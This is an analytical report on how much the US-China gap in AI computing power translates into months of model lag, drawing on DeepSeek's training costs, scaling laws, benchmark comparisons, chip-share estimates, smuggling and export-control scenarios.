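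When chips are scarce, the price of a training run is less useful to know than how large a run a developer could do with the chips it can get, and what it would have to give up. RAND compares a country with few chips to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make one flagship product if it neglects the others. China almost certainly has enough chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but the price per chip doesn't account for the experiments and services that the run would displace.

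### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known evidence for cheap training in China is DeepSeek's V3 model. The company's technical report of December 2024 gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

The total covers the main training run, an extension that lets the model handle longer texts, and the final tuning. It excludes salaries and the cost of buying the hardware, and DeepSeek states that it also excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The run used 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $60 million at the H100's price of $30,000, before adding servers and a network. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1, its reasoning model, at $294,000, but that covers only the additional training.

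The figure is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to rent the computing power for one run. People mistakenly compare it with an American company's entire budget or take it as the price of computation in China.

V3 was cheap to train because it needed little computation. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/300 of the computation in the run priced in this section. DeepSeek got about 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. xAI got roughly 1.0 × 10^18 for Grok 4 the following year, so DeepSeek paid about 1.7 times as much per operation. At DeepSeek's rate, 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.7 billion, close to the result for used A100s.

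The assumption of 40% utilisation at 8 bits may be optimistic. DeepSeek's V3, one of the first large models trained mostly with 8-bit arithmetic, used only about 17% of the H800's peak 8-bit speed during training. If American developers did no better on GB300s, their run would cost about $590 million, and their advantage over a developer using A100s at 40% of peak 16-bit speed would shrink to about threefold.

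## How many months of AI progress is a compute gap worth?

A developer with only a tenth of its rival's computing power will probably match the rival's current model in seven to ten months, as long as its computing power keeps growing and it can use the newest methods. If its computing power stays the same, catching up will take one to two years. In tests, Chinese models usually trail American ones by a similar seven or eight months. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because the compute gap between particular Chinese and American models has often been much larger than tenfold.

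### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and researchers call their average error on unseen text the loss. More training compute lowers the loss in a regular way, known as a scaling law. In its simplest form:

loss = a × compute^(−b)

Researchers fit the constants a and b to measurements. Multiplying compute by ten always multiplies the loss by 10^(−b), whatever the starting point. Early studies of language models put b at about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cut what remained by another 11%. (More careful versions add a constant for the part of a text that no model could predict, which makes the returns diminish faster.)

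A model with lower loss is usually more capable, but Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which includes loss, from capabilities, meaning the problems a model can solve. Performance improves smoothly with compute, while some capabilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, have appeared quite suddenly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests, comes closer to measuring capabilities. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score has risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Training compute grew several-fold in each of those years, so each doubling of compute seems to go with a roughly equal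 gain in points.

### Turning a ratio into months

Developers also keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, such as better model designs and cleaner training data. This is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats it as a multiplier, so a method that halves the compute needed for a capability is worth as much as doubling the compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year.

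Suppose the leader has just trained a model with G times as much effective compute as the follower can manage today. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, so after t years it has multiplied by g^t. The follower matches the leader's model when g^t equals G, which gives:

lag in years = ln(G) ÷ ln(g)

If the gap is tenfold and the follower gains only from better algorithms, which triple its effective compute each year, the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1 years. If the follower's training compute also grows fivefold a year, as it has for frontier models, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the lag is about ten months.

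Threefold a year is now at the low end of the estimates for algorithmic progress. Aigazine's *AI training compute efficiency is growing up to 10x per year* reports two sets of estimates from 2025. The central estimates are threefold to eightfold by Ho and colleagues and about tenfold by Scher, with error bars that extend considerably higher. The table shows the lag in months at both ends of this range.

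| Growth of the follower's effective compute per year | 2-fold gap | 5-fold gap | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (algorithms only, low estimate) | 7.6 | 18 | 25 | 50 |
| 10-fold (algorithms only, high estimate) | 3.6 | 8.4 | 12 | 24 |
| 15-fold (low estimate, compute growing 5-fold) | 3.1 | 7.1 | 10 | 20 |
| 50-fold (high estimate, compute growing 5-fold) | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 14 |

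If algorithms improve 5.5-fold a year, a middle estimate, a follower with a tenfold compute gap lags by 16 months if its computing power stays fixed and by about eight months if it grows. Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress therefore matters less than whether the follower can keep adding computing power.

The formula gives the time the follower needs to match the leader's current model, so it leaves out the leader's own growth. By then the leader has a better model. If the leader's effective compute grows faster than the follower's, the next lag will be longer.

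A follower whose hardware is frozen falls further behind, but by less than the cost multiples suggest. Even if it raises its spending as fast as the leader, the compute gap doubles about every 2.1 years. Each doubling adds 2 to 3.5 months to the lag, depending on how fast algorithms improve. The follower falls behind slowly as long as it can keep paying, but the growing cost multiple can price it out altogether.

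### Scharre's two to three years

Scharre expected hardware-restricted developers to reach a given level of capability two to three years after the frontier, as long as better algorithms remained widely available. The study assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or grows 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, better algorithms close a tenfold compute gap in 2.3 years. The study's dollar figures imply that costs differ by a factor of about 7 in 2026 and 12 in 2028, gaps that would take 2.0 and 2.5 years to close. The two-to-three-year delay is therefore consistent with a follower that gains only from better algorithms.

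A tenfold gap could take anywhere from 1.5 to 3.6 years to close, because Scharre's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 5.3 to 13 months.

The estimate also assumes that the follower keeps its budget flat while it waits. If its spending grew 2.4-fold a year, as the study projects for the leaders, it would close a tenfold gap in about 15 months even without better chips.

Some of the dollar figures attached to the delay are too low. According to the study, a model that costs a restricted developer over $10 billion in 2026 would cost around $50 million by 2030 through algorithmic progress alone. But if algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, training becomes only about 52 times cheaper in four years, so the model would still cost around $200 million. The study's figure is right only if price-performance also improves nearly fourfold, and the study assumes the restricted developer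 gets none of that improvement. The same error affects the 2028 model, whose cost should fall from $120 billion to about $2.3 billion by 2032, not to the study's $600 million. The delay of two to three years doesn't depend on these amounts.

### Followers reach old levels while leaders move on

Cheaper chips and better algorithms help everyone who can get them. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects to explain why followers still don't catch up. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model every year, and the largest budgets buy models that nobody has had before.

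In their example, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual each spend a constant amount. The investor is the first to train a model with a new capability. The company can afford to train one a period later, and the individual a period after that, but by then the investor's models are far better. All three improve over time, but the investor stays ahead of the company, and the company stays ahead of the individual.

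The value of such a lead depends on the task. Where performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, followers eventually get models that are just as useful. In trading or court, where one side gains by beating the other, even a slightly better model may bring large rewards. If a capability appears suddenly, only the leader has it until followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use that time to find and repair security flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Seven months would be useful for that, but hardly enough to repair every old system.

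### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier came from the United States.

Chinese scores barely changed in the second half of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 models of July and September, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking of November and DeepSeek-V3.2 of December all scored about 145. The best American score rose from 150, for GPT-5 in August, to 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. At 14 points a year, the year-end gap of nearly nine points equals about seven and a half months of progress. But individual scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2 Thinking is about four points wide, which equals more than three months of progress.

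Two other measures are consistent with the average. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government agency, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks* reports that the best Chinese open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) were about seven months behind on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

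Other evidence from 2026 is more favourable to China. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it came third on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The Artificial Analysis ranking deserves more weight, since a developer can choose which tests to publish.

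Epoch AI also found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were only four months behind the best closed ones on average (an earlier estimate was three months). Chinese developers make many of the strongest open-weight models, so this is a rough guide to how far behind they are. But the average gap in scores was eight points, which would be nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two measures can differ because the best score rises in jumps.

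It isn't clear whether the lag is growing. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that the best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 ECI points a year, while the frontier as a whole gained 16.6. At those rates, the lag would grow by more than two months a year. Using Epoch AI's current figure of 14 points a year for the frontier, it would grow by less than a month a year. None of these comparisons includes GPT-6.2, OpenAI's autumn 2026 model.

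### Why is the lag so short?

Chinese models have done much better than one would expect from their training compute. The table pairs models from Epoch AI's data that had similar scores. The last column is calculated assuming that each year the follower's compute grows fivefold and its algorithms improve 5.5-fold.

| American model and score | Chinese model and score | Ratio of training compute | Time between releases | Lag from the formula |
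|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version), 141.8 | 8 | 3 months | 8 months |
| Grok 3, 138.7 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version), 136.5 | 100 | 1 month | 17 months |
| Grok 4, 147.4 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 145.1 | 120 | 4 months | 17 months |

Comparisons with the two Grok models probably overstate the effect, because xAI seems to have got unusually little out of its compute. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, by Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimate. It is harder to dismiss the Claude comparison, in which DeepSeek matched Anthropic's score within three months using an eighth as much compute.

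Imported chips don't explain this, because the ratios in the table are based on the amount of computation, whichever chips did it. H800s and rented American chips do help to explain how Chinese developers could do training runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP at all.

Open weights explain little of it either, because the best American models are closed. OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, scored 139.6, well below the Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released the month before. Chinese developers can learn from each other's open models, but downloading American ones wouldn't have been enough to reach a score of 145.

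Shared methods help more, because a developer who starts later can use what others have published in the meantime. But at 5.5-fold a year, three months of algorithmic progress amounts to a factor of only 1.5. That is too little to explain a factor of eight, so either DeepSeek's methods were already better than Anthropic's, at least for the tasks in the index, or the compute estimates are well off.

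A follower can also train its model to imitate the answers of a rival's stronger model, which developers call distillation. This gives the follower some of the benefit of the rival's compute without repeating the computation. Distillation would explain both the low compute and why Chinese models keep following American ones by a few months without overtaking them. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the progress comes from distillation, since developers have every reason not to discuss it.

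Part of the answer may be that much of the progress in those years needed little extra compute. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text and then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) infers from OpenAI's data that nearly all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from this second stage. The second stage can be cheap, as it was for DeepSeek's R1. While the leaders were gaining so much from it, their advantage in pretraining compute mattered less.

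Ivanov measured how much open-weight models improved without better pretraining. The 19 models date from January 2025 to July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Among models whose pretraining was equally good, judged by how well they predicted text, scores rose 6.9 points a year. That is about half (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the total rate of 13.3 points a year. A follower that couldn't improve its pretraining would therefore need about 14 months instead of seven to gain eight points. The estimate may not apply to closed models, and reinforcement learning now sometimes requires substantial compute.

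Public tests may also make the lag look shorter than it is. The American agency found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested, and the gap on FrontierMath was larger on the harder problems. If developers train their models with well-known tests in mind, scores on those tests will rise faster than general ability. Comparing models by release date also introduces error, because American companies use better models internally than the ones they sell. OpenAI's data include an unreleased model that is ahead of GPT-6.2.

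### Do better methods reach everyone?

The formula assumes that the follower gets new methods as soon as the leader does. Scharre warned that capabilities would spread more slowly if the leading companies published less, and Pilz and colleagues think this has already begun. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mostly when employees change companies, details leak or someone else has the same idea. Those routes probably work less well between the United States and China than within either country.

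Secrecy about algorithms could widen the gap faster than a lack of better chips does. If the leader's algorithms improved 5.5-fold a year and the follower's only threefold, the gap in effective compute would grow 1.8-fold a year. Missing out on better chips widens it about 1.4-fold a year.

How long a new method stays with one company seems to vary a lot. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of blog comments, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have sped up by adopting the same method later, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, an American rival with good access to chips needed about a year to catch up. DeepSeek was quicker, releasing R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. R1 scored 139.3, above the 136.6 of OpenAI's o1-mini.

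Some methods, even public ones, also work less well for a developer with less compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a new model design improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but 4 in a run of 10^25. If the benefit grew steadily between those sizes, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get a factor of 3.1 instead of 4. A tenfold gap in compute would become a 13-fold gap in effective compute, which would lengthen the lag by about a tenth. The effect is small for a gap of this size, but it would add up if many new methods worked this way.

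The best evidence of gains inside a single company comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the loss that 13 models since GPT-3.5 had on the same sample of the company's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss, on a logarithmic scale called log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the factor between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

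Under the simple scaling law, for loss to fall seven times faster, the yearly growth factor of effective compute has to be raised to about the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow about 140-fold a year. A follower that relied on published methods and ordinary growth in compute couldn't keep up with that for long.

However, much of the jump may be a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and fixed the problem around March 2026, which let it apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it already had. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 to 0.05 a year. That is about twice the earlier rate, a much more believable acceleration than the jump taken alone.

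Anthropic's loss curve fits this explanation. Kaplan (2026) responded in December by publishing it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies use different data, so their curves can't show which has the better models, but OpenAI may have been catching up with at least one rival on pretraining.

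The faster fall in loss hasn't produced a matching jump in test scores, and neither the ECI nor METR's index shows a change in trend in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers to reason, and that improving this can raise scores without lowering loss. Kaplan likewise says large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models while hardly changing their loss. A company's private gains in pretraining therefore don't translate directly into months of lead.

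Compute gaps could still come to matter more. The average lag of seven months covers 2023 to 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved and followers could gain a great deal from reinforcement learning that took little compute. If larger pretraining runs are again driving progress, and the methods behind them stay secret, a tenfold gap will probably put Chinese developers more months behind than it did in 2025.

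## Does a lead in total computing power feed on itself?

The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Many people in the industry expect such a lead to grow by itself, because companies can use computing power to earn money for more chips and to speed up AI research. Both effects are visible inside American companies. The gap between the two countries may also have widened, but export controls explain that at least as well as a feedback loop does.

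### Who has the chips?

Besides training their best models, developers use chips to run experiments, produce artificial training data and serve users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. A country's total stock of chips therefore matters in ways that aren't reflected in the cost of one training run.

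The best-known estimate gives the United States 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculated these shares by adding up the performance of the large systems it identified in March 2025. Those systems made up only 10% to 20% of world capacity, so the estimate assumes that the rest is distributed similarly. It also assigns each machine to the country where it is located, even if a company in another country rents it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's data as a lower bound because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

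Epoch AI has since tried two other methods, one of which starts from chip sales. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%. This count leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The other method uses customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of computing power since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips made in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

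Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the restricted NVIDIA chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If those chips provide as much computing power per watt as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025, they equal about 1.4 million H100s. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range, though the SemiAnalysis figure may include another year of smuggling.

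Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips is about a third of all the computing power in China, which implies a Chinese total of around two million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the time. But China's stock is growing. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the growth in world capacity at about 3.3-fold a year, so a country that merely keeps a 10% share more than triples its computing power every year.

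### Ten times as many AI workers?

RAND argued in 2025 that the main American advantage is total computing power, which a comparison of each country's best models doesn't capture. Training one model takes a small part of a country's chips, so China can compete by giving enough of them to a single developer. But every running copy of the finished model needs its own chips. If each copy is like a remote employee, a country with ten times the computing power can employ ten times as many in drug research, logistics or AI research itself. It can also support more developers at the frontier and sell more AI services abroad.

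The distinction is good, but the factor of ten is doubtful. The commentary includes a chart that gives the United States 77% of computing power and China 12%, a ratio of only 6.4. The commentary also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, but they ended the year about seven months behind.

Processing performance is also a poor measure of how many AI workers a country can run, because running models depends more on memory. The H20s sold to China equal 225,000 H100s in processing performance but about 1.8 million in memory speed. China's disadvantage in AI workers is therefore probably smaller than its disadvantage in training.

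The value of extra workers also depends on what is left for them to do. A company that already has enough AI programmers gains little from doubling their number, and drug researchers still have to wait for clinical trials. Seven times as many AI workers would give the United States a large advantage, but surely much less than seven times the output.

### Revenue that buys chips

A developer with more computing power can train a better model and serve more customers. It spends the added revenue on more chips, and can then train an even better model. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop.

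OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated because it counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, while the two companies' combined revenue grew 14-fold. This is what one would expect if computing power and revenue grow together, though it doesn't prove that either caused the other.

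The six leading Chinese developers earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. Their larger backers also spend less. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 alone. On average, each American company plans to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

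More revenue wouldn't help a Chinese developer much if it couldn't spend the money on chips. Export controls therefore interrupt the loop in China, where revenue would otherwise buy more computing power, but not in the United States. This is probably the best reason to think that controls could produce a widening gap even if American and Chinese developers were equally good.

The American loop is also vulnerable because revenue doesn't yet cover the spending. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that expenses at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were two to three times their revenue. Investors cover the difference because they expect the growth to continue, and a bad year could make them stop.

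Chip production will limit the leading developers' growth even if they have unlimited money. Their computing power has been growing faster than the world's stock of chips because they have been taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that once they hold most of that stock, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production much further would take dramatic changes in the economy.

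Cheap competitors could also take the revenue. *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*, an article from the asset manager Evli, cites Bloomberg figures for OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and Chinese developers' small revenues suggest that much of this use is very cheap or that the money goes elsewhere.

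Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead also helps Chinese models spread. When an American data centre runs a Chinese model, OpenAI or Anthropic may lose a customer, but the American cloud company that owns the data centre still earns money it can spend on chips. Income from existing chips might then keep enlarging the American stock of chips while doing less for American models.

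### Research that needs computing power

The second loop is in AI research. A developer uses AI systems to write code, design experiments and interpret results. These systems help find methods that get more capability out of the same computing power, and the improved models are then better at research. The developer needs chips both to run the systems and to test the ideas they produce.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) claims that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". The claim relies on a feedback loop. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements, and each improvement is worth more to a developer with more chips to apply it to.

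The strength of the loop depends on whether research is short of ideas or of experiments. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers an extreme case in which AI makes the research workforce a thousand times larger and every member as good as the best human researcher. If computing power stays the same, research speeds up only 25-fold in the group's model, because the researchers spend so much time waiting for chips.

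This result doesn't justify dismissing China's larger supply of scientists, as the essay does when it says that having two to four times as much talent "barely even registers". If research speed rises as a fixed power of the size of the workforce, the result implies a power of about 0.47, so four times as many researchers would make research 1.9 times as fast. The effect of headcount alone would be smaller, because the imagined workforce is also more skilled than today's, but it could still offset part of a lead in computing power.

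The shortage of chips also limits the leader. A developer can't turn a thousandfold increase in AI researchers into a thousandfold increase in progress, and those AI researchers run on the same chips needed to serve paying customers. Using more chips for research may leave less revenue to buy the next ones.

There are signs that this loop has started. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying, among other claims that IFP examines in a report, that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development. The signers know much more about this than outsiders do, but they were giving their judgment rather than a measurement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, concludes that AI can't yet build its own successors without human help, though it may be getting close. OpenAI's pretraining improved suddenly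 in 2026, which could have come from a research loop or from the company fixing an old problem.

Leaks weaken the loop more than anything else. The AI Futures Project thinks leaks keep the leading companies of both countries within about a year of each other. If every American method reached China after six months, better American research could never put China more than six months behind in methods.

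Those six months could matter more over time, though. If algorithms become 5.5 times more efficient each year, a follower six months behind has algorithms about 2.3 times less efficient than the leader's. If AI researchers doubled the pace, the same delay would leave the follower's algorithms 5.5 times less efficient. The lead could therefore grow even if the delay stayed constant, as long as research kept accelerating.

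Chinese developers can also use the leader's AI models as researchers. Anthropic complains that they get around its access rules and use American models to speed up their own research. A follower with few chips may gain a lot this way, since the model runs on the American company's chips. The follower still needs its own chips for experiments.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the American lead in computing power to compound much in the near term. It forecasts that the United States will keep about 75% of advanced AI chips and China about 15% through 2027, and that Chinese models will be three to six months behind through 2028.

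A fivefold national lead produces such a short delay in this forecast because the Americans divide their chips among many companies. The essay forecasts that the leading American developer will have 15% to 20% of the world's computing power in 2026 and 2027. China would put two-thirds of its chips into one national project with 10% of the world's total. The leading American developer would then have at most twice as much computing power as the Chinese project.

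*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that the concentration of chips matters more than national totals. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025. By its estimate, China could match the largest American clusters, then about 100,000 chips, by pooling its own, but this would stop working around 2030, when a frontier training run would need millions of chips.

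From what is publicly visible, neither country has concentrated its chips as much as the AI Futures Project expected. OpenAI had about 9% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. In China, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. One data centre is weak evidence, however, because a national project could be secret or spread over several sites.

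Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. The United States achieved this by stopping smuggling, closing off foreign data centres, restricting chipmaking equipment and preventing Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. In the other, Washington has done too little, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has adopted AI quickly at home and sold it cheaply abroad.

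Anthropic doesn't show how it gets from these policies to a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper cites an estimate that, if the United States tightened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. By the lag formula, an 11-fold gap means a lag of seven to 11 months if Chinese computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, and 12 to 26 months if it stops growing. The paper's favourable scenario therefore requires Chinese computing power to almost stop growing, or American methods to become much harder to copy.

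Anthropic also has a strong interest in the outcome because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones. In the paper, it asks Washington to tighten controls on its competitors' chips, make it clearly illegal to train on a rival's answers without permission, and promote American AI abroad. The argument may still be right, but 12 to 24 months is best read as what Anthropic thinks its preferred policies could achieve.

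Rhodium Group, a research firm, makes the effect of policy easier to see. It estimates how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese firms, counting what those firms can rent:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production disappoints | 2030, if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deal that lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
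| Strict enforcement and no more H200 licences | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 ratio from six to 12 because Chinese firms lose access to chips, so the increase doesn't depend on the American lead feeding on itself. Under the lag formula, a doubling adds two to three months to the lag if Chinese computing power keeps growing fivefold a year. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies.

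Some forecasters expect China's share of total computing power to rise. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which follows forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, puts it at around 11% now and 15% by 2031. The current figure measures electricity rather than calculations, which overstates China's share because its chips are less efficient. Still, a rising share is hard to reconcile with a lead that compounds for the rest of the decade. The AI Futures Project thinks China will be in a strong position if AI's most rapid progress comes only in the 2030s, when Chinese factories may have caught up and China's plentiful electricity will matter more.

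### Why the lead might matter little

If AI stops improving much, followers will eventually catch up and a lead in computing power will lose most of its value. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) made this case in February, arguing that scaling had "hit a wall". It said that strict controls would then only make American chipmakers lose their Chinese customers.

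AI progress has not stopped. Anthropic's paper reports that the makers of Firefox, using its Claude Mythos Preview model, fixed more security flaws in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. Test scores have kept rising, and customers have been paying far more for the newest models. The argument about what would happen if progress stopped is still sound, because nobody knows how long progress will continue. But a country that acts as if progress had already stopped could give up its advantage when it matters most.

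Imitation is a more immediate threat to the lead. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts don't think this is the only reason Chinese models have improved. A follower that trains this way can also sell a similar model for less, which takes revenue from the leader.

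So far, the delay of Chinese models behind American ones doesn't show much compounding. It averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and one official American estimate in 2026 was eight months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), written after the new controls and a crackdown on copying, puts the possible delay at up to nine months. These differences are too small to establish a trend, but they don't rule one out, because Chinese developers could until recently rent new American chips abroad.

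*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that getting AI into wide use quickly now matters as well as producing the best model first. Smaller models can do many jobs well, and a hospital or factory that uses one every day may benefit more than a rival that waits for a better model. Anthropic partly agrees, accepting in its paper that China could overcome a deficit in model quality by adopting AI faster.

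But adoption also needs chips, so this argument doesn't eliminate the advantage in AI workers that RAND describes. If small models on cheap chips can handle most of the useful tasks, China may have enough computing power to spread AI widely. If the most valuable work needs large models that reason for hours, a chip shortage will limit how many companies can use those models.
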